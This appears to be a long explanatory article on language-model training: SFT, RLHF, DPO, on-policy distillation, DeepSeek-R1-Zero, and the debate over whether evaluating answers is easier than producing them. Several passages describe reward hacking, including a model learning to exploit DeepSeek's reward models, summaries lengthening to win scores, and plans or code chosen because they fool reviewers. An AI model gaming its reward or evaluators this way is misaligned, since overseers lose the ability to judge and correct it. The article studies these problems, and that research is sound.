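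The drawback is that all the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If a solution has nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth, the update makes all ten less probable. The correct steps regain probability only because they also appear in other solutions that reach the right answer, so the model needs many samples to learn which step was wrong.

### Whose text, and what signal

RLHF differs from SFT in both the text the model trains on and the signal it gets about that text. Other methods change only one of these, or change both in a different way, so researchers can compare the methods to tell what each change contributes.

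| Method | Text the model trains on | Signal | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Written by people or another model | Each next token | Written answers, or another model |
| DAgger | The model's own | The right next action | A correction for each situation the model reaches |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own | Another model's probabilities for each token | Prompts and a teacher model |
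| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Stored pairs of answers | Which answer is better | Comparisons |
| RLHF | The model's own | One score per answer | Comparisons, to fit the reward model |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward | The model's own | One score per answer | Tests or reference answers |

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective, a score minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$, the best policy is

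$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, which is hard to calculate, cancels. Putting the policy's implied reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss on one comparison:

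$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

At the start of training, the two policies are the same, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the difference is 0.69, the implied probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41.

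DPO uses judgments instead of written answers, so like RLHF, it addresses the cost of demonstrations. But its prefixes come from a fixed dataset. If a developer samples the pairs from the SFT model, they match the model's own text only at the first update, because the model then changes and the pairs don't. DAgger and on-policy distillation train on the model's current text, but they use a target for every token rather than a score for the whole answer. Exposure bias therefore depends on whose text the model trains on, not on the type of training signal, which instead affects the cost of demonstrations.

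A model's own text no longer matches its probabilities exactly once the model is updated. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes SFT on answers that the model Qwen3-32B had just written. The model became worse at following instructions, even though training on answers sampled from its own probabilities should change nothing on average. This is probably because any finite sample differs a little from those probabilities, so the first updates change the model slightly, and from then on it is training on the text of a different model. Reinforcement learning isn't perfectly on-policy either. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 updates, so the last update used text from the model as it was 15 updates earlier.

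### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a teacher model writes answers and a student model learns to copy them by SFT. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, instead had the student write the answers. The teacher gave its probabilities for the next token at every position, and training brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. They based the method on DAgger, with the teacher replacing the expert. A human expert would take hours to correct thousands of situations, but a teacher model needs to process each answer only once.

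In a common version of the method, each token has its own advantage,

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.18. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning, while the final wrong answer got almost none because it was predictable from the text before it. A single score for the whole answer would have penalized every token equally.

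Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. It improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. On summaries, the on-policy method trained on 5% of the articles beat standard distillation trained on the whole dataset, without using any human-written summaries.

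On-policy distillation also takes less computing than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers, whose model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT. From there, the score rose to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. In its own test, Thinking Machines raised a student model's score from 60% to 70% and estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less computing than more SFT would have. The estimate is an extrapolation because nobody ran the longer SFT.

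These comparisons leave out the training needed to produce a good teacher. In another test, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, but the 70 updates had to come first because distillation could only pass on what the teacher had learned. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that single scores are most useful for models that can discover better behaviour, and token-by-token guidance for passing that behaviour on to other models. A student that matches its teacher perfectly performs only as well as the teacher, just as SFT on human answers is limited by the ability of the people who wrote them.

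Developers therefore often use the two in sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, each a specialist in one field. The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines finetuned Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, which lowered the model's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83% without removing what the model had learned about the company.

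### When the teacher has to continue from a mistake

In 2026, several teams directly tested how well a teacher can continue from a student's text, which Wang and colleagues' measurements didn't show. The teams let the teacher finish the student's partial solutions. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), the student solved 73.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone and the teacher solved 85.8%. The more of a solution the student had already written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer.

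The teacher's advantage must eventually disappear, because once the student has written the whole solution, the teacher has nothing left to do and its success rate equals the student's. The important question is how early this happens. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the advantage shrank rapidly as the student's part grew longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examined right and wrong solutions separately and found a marked decline on the wrong ones, so its method trains on all of a correct solution but only the beginning of an incorrect one.

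In the study of position bias, a student that got the teacher's guidance only on the first 30% of each answer did about as well as one that got it throughout, while a student that got it only on the last 30% learned almost nothing. The teacher may be unreliable near the end of an answer. The ice cube example also suggests that there may be little to correct there even if the teacher is right, because late tokens often follow from earlier ones. Either explanation is a reason to give early tokens more weight. After ten updates, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 49.3% on AIME 2025 with the extra weight and 42.4% without it. By the end of training, the scores were 49.7% and 48.0%, so the main benefit was faster learning.

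Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, found that a teacher's guidance was more useful on students' wrong answers than on their right ones, which left little to improve. This is compatible with the other results if most of the useful guidance on a wrong answer comes before or around the first error. However, *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that training an already capable student only on problems it couldn't solve moved its probabilities closer to the teacher's but lowered its accuracy on new problems. After a wrong step, the teacher's most probable next words often continue from it, so matching the teacher there doesn't correct the mistake.

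One remedy, from *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), is to first train the teacher by reinforcement learning to reach correct solutions from beginnings the student wrote, and then distill from it as usual.

Other failures come from shortcuts in the calculation. Comparing probabilities for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so developers often compare only the teacher's most probable tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) showed that the resulting loss doesn't limit how much probability the student gives to the other tokens. With one pair of models, that share kept growing and the student scored 68.8% on MATH-500. Adding a single term for the share to the loss raised the score to 77.9%.

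### Correcting the model's drafts by hand

People can also guide a model's own text token by token, if the model does most of the writing. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this from the Chinese company StepFun. An annotator reads the model's answer up to the first wrong token and either picks a replacement from the model's 20 most probable alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. In one example, the annotator changes "triangles" to "shapes" and later changes the start of "parallelogram" to "trapezoid". The annotator keeps making corrections until the answer is good enough to use as a demonstration.

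After a correction, DAgger keeps the mistake in the prefix, so the learner practises recovering from it, whereas the finished answer in onPanda contains no mistake and teaches the model to avoid it. onPanda also saves each draft, which can serve as the worse answer in a comparison with the corrected one.

Three annotators compared the tool with two other methods on 21 requests to describe an image. In post-editing, they rewrote the model's answer until it was good enough. In ranking, they ordered four answers and noted whether the best one was usable.

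| Method | Median time per prompt | Mean time per prompt | Prompts with a usable answer | Perplexity under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level correction | 330 s | 516 s | 21 of 21 | 1.18 |
| Post-editing | 681 s | 711 s | 21 of 21 | 1.60 |
| Ranking four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 11 of 21 | 1.16 |

Token-level correction took 52% less time than post-editing by the median but only 27% less by the mean, which determines what a developer pays. Part of the saving comes from preventing repeated errors. After an annotator corrects the first mention of a wrong shape, the model usually continues with the right one, while a person editing the whole answer has to fix every mention.

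The model's untouched answers had a perplexity of 1.17, so the corrected answers stayed close to the model's own writing, while the edited ones did not. In StepFun's regular production work, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens in accepted answers, and annotators chose 2.1% from the list and typed the remaining 0.9%.

Ranking was no slower in median time, but on nearly half of the prompts none of the four answers was usable. Ranking unusable answers still shows which is better, but it can't supply a good answer that the model failed to produce, which a person can do by typing a single correct word.

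The test was small, used different software for each method, and didn't include writing an answer from scratch. Yang and colleagues also haven't yet trained a model to see whether the corrections improve it. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same token as the first error only 31% of the time. The method also depends on the model making few errors, because an annotator who has to make several corrections in every sentence is effectively writing the answer.

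### Whether an evaluator is enough

Scores can train a model without any demonstrations, but developers can't always skip SFT, because an evaluator can only score answers that the model produces. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores, so developers look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

The arithmetic example shows how strongly this depends on the starting point. Let $p$ be the model's probability of answering 14. An SFT step on a demonstration of that answer raises the model's adjustable number in proportion to $1-p$. A policy-gradient step raises it, on average, in proportion to $p(1-p)$. The extra factor of $p$ makes the policy-gradient step five times weaker than the SFT step at $p = 0.2$, and a thousand times weaker at $p = 0.001$. Reinforcement learning therefore barely works when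 the model almost never gives the right answer, which is when SFT is strongest.

Sampling more answers helps only up to a point. With 16 answers per question, as in DeepSeek's training, a model that succeeds 15% of the time gets at least one right answer on 93% of questions. At a 1% success rate, this falls to 15% of questions, and at 0.1%, to 1.6%. Thinking Machines similarly describes reinforcement learning as a search that needs some success to start from.

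The best-known attempt to do without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with a short instruction to write its reasoning before its answer. Programs checked the answer and whether the model had kept to this format, but put no other requirement on the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided SFT because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. People often leave out the checking and second thoughts that lead to a solution, so a model that copies their solutions doesn't learn these steps.

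Training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in all. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait", although it had not been finetuned on examples of this.

This shows that SFT isn't always necessary, but demonstrations may still be. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages also included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The many worked solutions in this data account for the 15.6% accuracy that reinforcement learning could build on.

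To test how much the result depended on other reasoning models' answers on the web, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before any output from the first reasoning models was public. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally finetuned version. Long reasoning can therefore develop without examples from other reasoning models, although this model had also learned from ordinary mathematical text.

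The method's success depends heavily on the quality of the starting model. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs large models. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, that reached 56.4% without SFT. Size alone can't explain these different results, so what a model learned in pretraining probably matters too.

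R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, because nothing in the score discouraged this. DeepSeek brought SFT back for R1, the model it released for general use. The table shows the scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often people would prefer the model's answers.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
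|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

A few thousand demonstrations improved instruction following more than all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did. The model trained on them was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, until reinforcement learning removed most of that gap. About 600,000 of the examples in stage 3 were the model's own solutions, which DeepSeek had filtered for correctness and readability. At that stage, an evaluator chose the demonstrations and people wrote few of them.

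SFT may have done lasting harm to R1's performance on some tasks. R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on a Chinese mathematics competition (88.1% against 78.8%) and on graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). These results fit DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style solutions limit a model, but the two models' other training also differed in amount and kind.

An evaluator was thus enough to improve a strong pretrained model on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek had no reliable score for writing and open-ended questions, so it relied mainly on SFT for those. It used reward models for only the last 400 updates because longer training with them taught the model to exploit them.

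### Distribution shift in the reward model

Training a model on its own text removes the mismatch between what it trains on and what it writes, but creates a new one for the reward model. The reward model learns from comparisons of answers written by an earlier policy, usually the SFT model, and then has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing.

Suppose the SFT model's summaries are between 20 and 40 tokens long, and labelers usually prefer the longer ones because those leave out less. A reward model can predict these choices well by giving higher scores to longer summaries. Reinforcement learning then makes the summaries longer. At 90 tokens the scores may still be rising, although no labeler has compared summaries of that length and people might find them tedious.

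This has the same form as exposure bias. If $e(y)$ is the reward model's error on an answer $y$, the harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{now}}}[e(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{then}}}[e(y)],$$

where $\pi_{\text{then}}$ is the policy whose answers the labelers compared and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current one. The difference is that a policy under SFT drifts into unfamiliar text by accident, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high scores, including scores that are too high.

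Good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule this out. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on the choices of labelers whose data they hadn't used in training, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. This suggests that reward models generalize to new labelers, but the answers being compared came from the same models that produced the training answers.

The KL penalty limits this drift. The other remedy works like DAgger. Labelers compare answers from the current best policy, the developer fits a new reward model to the enlarged dataset, and reinforcement learning continues with the new scores. Ouyang and colleagues say a developer can repeat this loop indefinitely. Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in weekly batches to address the same drift.

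Each round takes more labeler time, which reduces the time saved by using judgments. A good demonstration stays good however much the model changes, but a comparison between two answers becomes less informative once the model no longer writes anything like either of them. Yang and colleagues point out that corrections made with onPanda lose value in the same way. A program that checks for the answer 14 doesn't need refitting, because 14 is correct whichever model writes it.

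## The argument that evaluating is easier than demonstrating

Scores are useful for training a model only if the evaluator can tell good answers from bad ones. The third premise in the case for RLHF is that telling them apart takes less skill or effort than writing a good answer. For some tasks it does. A person who could never write a good joke can pick the funnier of two in seconds. But an expert may need weeks to check a large program for security holes and still miss one.

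### Four kinds of evaluation

"Evaluation" can mean at least four jobs, and they differ greatly in difficulty. The table applies each to a summary of the beach post.

| Job | Question about the summary | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Is B better than A? | One important difference |
| Checking against a fixed standard | Is it at most 50 tokens long? | A count |
| Judging overall quality | How good is it, from 1 to 7? | An impression of the whole, on a scale the labeler has to keep steady |
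| Finding every flaw | Is anything wrong or missing? | A single flaw if there is one, otherwise a check of everything |

In RLHF, labelers mostly compare answers, which is easy when the answers clearly differ. If summaries A and B both give the wrong day for a man's date, a labeler who misses the error can still correctly prefer B for mentioning that it is his first date. But that preference contains no information about the shared error, so training on it can't teach the model to avoid it.

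Finding every flaw is usually the hardest job. Suppose an essay contains five errors and a reader notices each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The reader notices at least one error 99.97% of the time, which is enough to reject the essay, but notices all five only 33% of the time. If the essay contains just one error, the reader misses it and approves the essay 20% of the time. Evaluation can therefore get harder as a model improves, because a reader is more likely to approve flawed work when it contains fewer errors.

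### Leike's argument from everyday judgments

Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, made the best-known case for the premise while at OpenAI. He wanted AI systems to do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and people to judge the results. His argument has three steps:

1. In many fields, judging work takes much less effort than doing it.
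2. People can therefore train AI systems on work that they couldn't do themselves, or couldn't do as fast, by judging what the systems produce.
3. When the work becomes too hard for people to judge alone, other AI systems can help them. As long as evaluation stays easier, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable system that produces the work.

To support the first step, Leike pointed out that sports audiences can tell who is winning although few of them could play at that level, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers also spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. If these assessments were worthless, he argued, companies that skipped them would do better than those that didn't.

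These examples are better evidence that judging is easy and useful than that it is accurate. A spectator who knows who won a chess game may not know which move lost it. Leike himself mentioned the market for nutritional supplements, where buyers can't measure what is in the pills and many products are poor.

Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees judged the same papers independently, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike called this very high, given that writing a paper takes about 80 times as long as reviewing it.

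Agreement of 77% is less impressive when compared with chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. With 77% agreement at that acceptance rate, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews contain some information about quality, but not enough to ensure that a second committee would accept an average accepted paper. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are correct, since two committees can make the same mistake.

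Leike also listed exceptions to the principle that evaluating is easier than demonstrating. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising one in encrypted data. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said the real question was whether the principle fails for anything people care about.

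### Wei's account of verification

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, classifies tasks by whether solving them takes more, about the same, or less effort than checking the answer. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

A developer can also make evaluation easier by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, which is in effect a demonstration without the working, anyone can mark a competition problem immediately. With a good set of tests, a program can check code that would be tedious to read. Both are examples of verifiable rewards. Someone still has to solve the problem or write the tests, so the developer saves effort by using that work many times.

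According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size meets all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, worked on problems like this.

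The conditions fit an automatic evaluator better than a human one, since no labeler can check thousands of answers in parallel within seconds. Wei's examples also mix different kinds of checking. He says a layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works, although building it takes engineers years. The layperson can confirm that photos load, but not that private messages are hidden from strangers.

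### What P and NP prove about judges

Computer scientists have a formal version of the idea. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof, called a certificate, that an algorithm can check within the same kind of limit. An example is the problem of whether a Sudoku puzzle, extended to grids of any size, has a solution. The certificate is a completed grid. On the usual nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm checks that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the original clues are unchanged.

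A second example is satisfiability, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, but checking one combination against 100 conditions with three variables each takes at most 300 look-ups. Clever algorithms don't have to try every combination, but most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no algorithm is fast on all such problems.

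If P ≠ NP, there are problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. As Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, it doesn't follow that checking is easier in general, because NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

One good combination certifies that the conditions can all hold, but when they can't, a short proof of that isn't known to exist in every case. Suppose the conditions describe an input that would make a program fail. One combination that meets them is enough to expose a bug, but proving that the program has no bug means ruling out every combination. Even for a perfect checker, finding one flaw can be a very different problem from certifying that there are none.

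The theory also describes how the number of steps grows on the hardest cases, not how long a human judge takes on an ordinary one. It assumes an exact standard and a checker that makes no mistakes, but nobody has an exact standard for a good summary, and labelers often make mistakes.

For a fixed yes-or-no question, verification need not be harder than solving, and this part of the analogy needs no conjecture. As a reader of Wentworth's post observed, a checker can always ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. For the 900-digit sum, the judge can add the numbers again and compare. But this does little to support the premise, which is supposed to cover answers that the judge could not have produced.

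### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, provided an unusually clear example of an answer that was hard to find and easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, the map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, which would mean that it never sends two different points to the same place.

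Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports he found using the company's model Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ for the three inputs and $u = 1 + xy$, its three outputs are

$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= u^3 z + y^2 u\,(4+3xy),\\ F_2 &= y + 3x u^2 z + 3x y^2 (4+3xy),\\ F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z. \end{aligned}$$

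The point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ goes to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, because every term containing $x$ or $y$ vanishes. Now take $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, where $u$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$:

$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,\\ F_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0,\\ F_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0. \end{aligned}$$

The map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The determinant must also be constant, and a longer but routine calculation shows that it equals −2 everywhere.

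Tao called this an "extremely quick verification" and thought brute force highly unlikely to find such a map. The determinant could have had degree 18, with over a thousand coefficients that all have to cancel, while three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Checks in another system, Lean, appeared the same day.

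Here the premise holds in its strongest form, since a student who knows some calculus can check an answer that generations of specialists didn't find. But the student only has to check one map against an exact standard. If the conjecture had been true in three dimensions, someone would have had to verify a proof covering every map. The answer was also harder to understand than to check, and most of Tao's long post explains why the construction works.

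An answer that is easy to check can still be hard to learn. A program that scored random maps on this test would give almost all of them zero, so reinforcement learning would have almost no reward signal to learn from.

### Summaries, jokes and essays

There is no exact standard for a good summary, and judging one requires knowledge of the source. In the timings by Wu and colleagues, comparing two summaries of a passage was much faster than writing one, but the labeler had to read the passage for either job. A judge who skims the passage loses the advantage because they can miss errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A model's summary of it reads well but sets the story in a medieval kingdom, even though the story's last words identify the king as Steve from the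 video game *Minecraft*.

For a joke, the judge's own reaction is most of the evidence, so there is little to look up. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) call this sort of gap between judging and producing aesthetic, and give the example of people who recognise Shakespeare's brilliance but can't write like him. They separate it from computational gaps, as in Sudoku, and factual ones, as when somebody recognises a name they couldn't recall. Comparing two jokes is about as easy as evaluation gets, but people laugh at different things, and a laugh doesn't show whether the joke is stolen.

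A long essay full of factual claims is harder to check than to write. If it makes 40 claims and each takes three minutes to look up, checking it takes two hours, while a model can write it in under a minute. The gap is smaller for a human writer, but the writer still has an advantage because they can keep to facts they know, while a checker has to look up whatever the essay claims. Supplying an exact source for every claim would shift the advantage back toward the checker. If that cut each check to 30 seconds, checking the whole essay would take 20 minutes.

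Comparing two essays may still be quick if one contains an obvious blunder. When both are fluent and confident, a labeler who doesn't have two hours to check them will probably judge the style. The resulting preference is real, but it contains almost no information about which essay is true.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

Wentworth's own counterexample to the premise is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since it can just print a word and end. But no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

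The replies to his post include a simpler example. Anyone can multiply the primes 10,007 and 10,009 to get 100,160,063. Someone who sees only the product has to search for its factors to confirm that it is the product of two primes. For much larger primes, this search is impractical. But if the answer includes the two factors, the multiplication is easy to check.

This suggests a general reply, which is to refuse answers that are hard to check. One reader compared the halting problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, the buyer can ask for a taller one. A buyer who can't tell whether a program halts can also ask for one that obviously does. Websites do something like this when they let users write comments in a simple markup language instead of HTML, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless.

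Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary. A producer looking for answers that pass inspection will avoid borderline cases and find ones that seem obviously fine. He also thought everyday experience gives a biased sample, since people mostly delegate work they can check. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost no one would feel competent to review. The same reader replied that if including an error carried the same penalty, no one would feel competent to write papers either.

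Leike admitted that when a program may be malicious and is too risky to run before review, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The reviewer has to search the whole program because an attacker could have hidden the flaw anywhere. But if another AI system points to a flaw, the reviewer only has to confirm it, which is usually easy, and in software a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. One reader had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

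Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice flaws that were hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Another reader objected that repeatedly finding and fixing flaws ends when the assistant finds no more, even though some may remain. The assistant's help turns some searches for every flaw into easy checks of single flaws, but it can't guarantee that every flaw has been found.

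In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extended the objection to ordinary purchases. He expects most goods in his house to have faults that make his life worse without his noticing, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable air conditioner that has a single hose to the window and averages 4.7 stars out of 5. A single-hose machine blows indoor air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cool air in front of the machine but don't notice the cooling lost to the leak.

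One reader answered that a buyer with little time doesn't need the best possible product, only one that is worth its price. This defends delegation and a modest form of the premise, since a buyer who misses the problem with the hose still couldn't have built a better air conditioner. Wentworth's point is a stronger objection to using ratings as a training signal, because a manufacturer guided only by star ratings would have no reason to add a second hose.

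Another of his examples is a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. If each worker has a 1% chance of error, the product fails 63% of the time. When it fails, the probability that a particular worker made a mistake rises only from 1% to 1.6%. Everyone can see that the product failed, but almost nobody can tell whether that worker's part was done correctly. A single score for a long answer leaves the same uncertainty about each step.

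### A research plan

Leike's conclusion depends on research, which presents several of these difficulties at once. A reviewer can quickly check whether a research plan has a control group, and can often tell which of two plans is more sensible. It is much harder to judge whether a plan will lead to a true and useful result. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. In that case the standard is clear, but the test is slow and expensive. For other research, such as theoretical work on how future AI systems might behave, experts may not agree on what result would count as success.

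A published result can also be hard to judge. Wentworth describes reading that a certain protein controls inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for suspicious statistics or poorly faked data, but one paper wouldn't give him enough information to know whether the claim was true.

Leike anticipated such doubts, arguing that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, a researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone, and human research would be in trouble too. This is a fair argument against total pessimism, but human researchers can also convince each other slowly, by repeating experiments and building on results, which a labeler with an hour per plan can't do. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes the middle position that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*,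 an earlier proposal of Leike's, raises the problem that selecting plans that look promising to reviewers also selects plans that fool them.

### Measuring the gap in models

Language models can both write and judge, so researchers can measure the two abilities in the same model. Saunders and colleagues finetuned OpenAI models to write summaries and to judge them, both by saying whether a summary had a flaw (discrimination) and by describing the flaw (critique). The same model learned all three tasks, so differences in performance between tasks couldn't come from using a more capable model for one of them.

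Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own summaries, whose flaws were harder to find. But the researchers saw no clear trend of critique catching up with discrimination, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they don't put into words. This matters because human evaluators can check a stated flaw against the source, but have to take a bare "yes, there is a flaw" on trust. Leike later described the gap between discrimination and critique as surprisingly small, though he worried that it didn't shrink in larger models.

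Labelers also missed many flaws on their own, and found about 50% more when they had a model's critiques. When a person had written a summary to mislead, labelers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. The summarized texts were fairly short, and labelers could read them in full.

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found what looks like the reverse of Leike's principle. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people 13 language tasks in two forms, producing an answer and choosing the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. In one task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate.

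The claim is that a model that writes as well as a person will judge worse than that person. Judging could still be easier than writing for both, and for images, the models in the study were more accurate at choosing than at generating. A writer can give any acceptable answer, but whoever supplies the wrong answers to a judge can make the task harder by designing them to be tempting. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a model as an evaluator just because it writes well.

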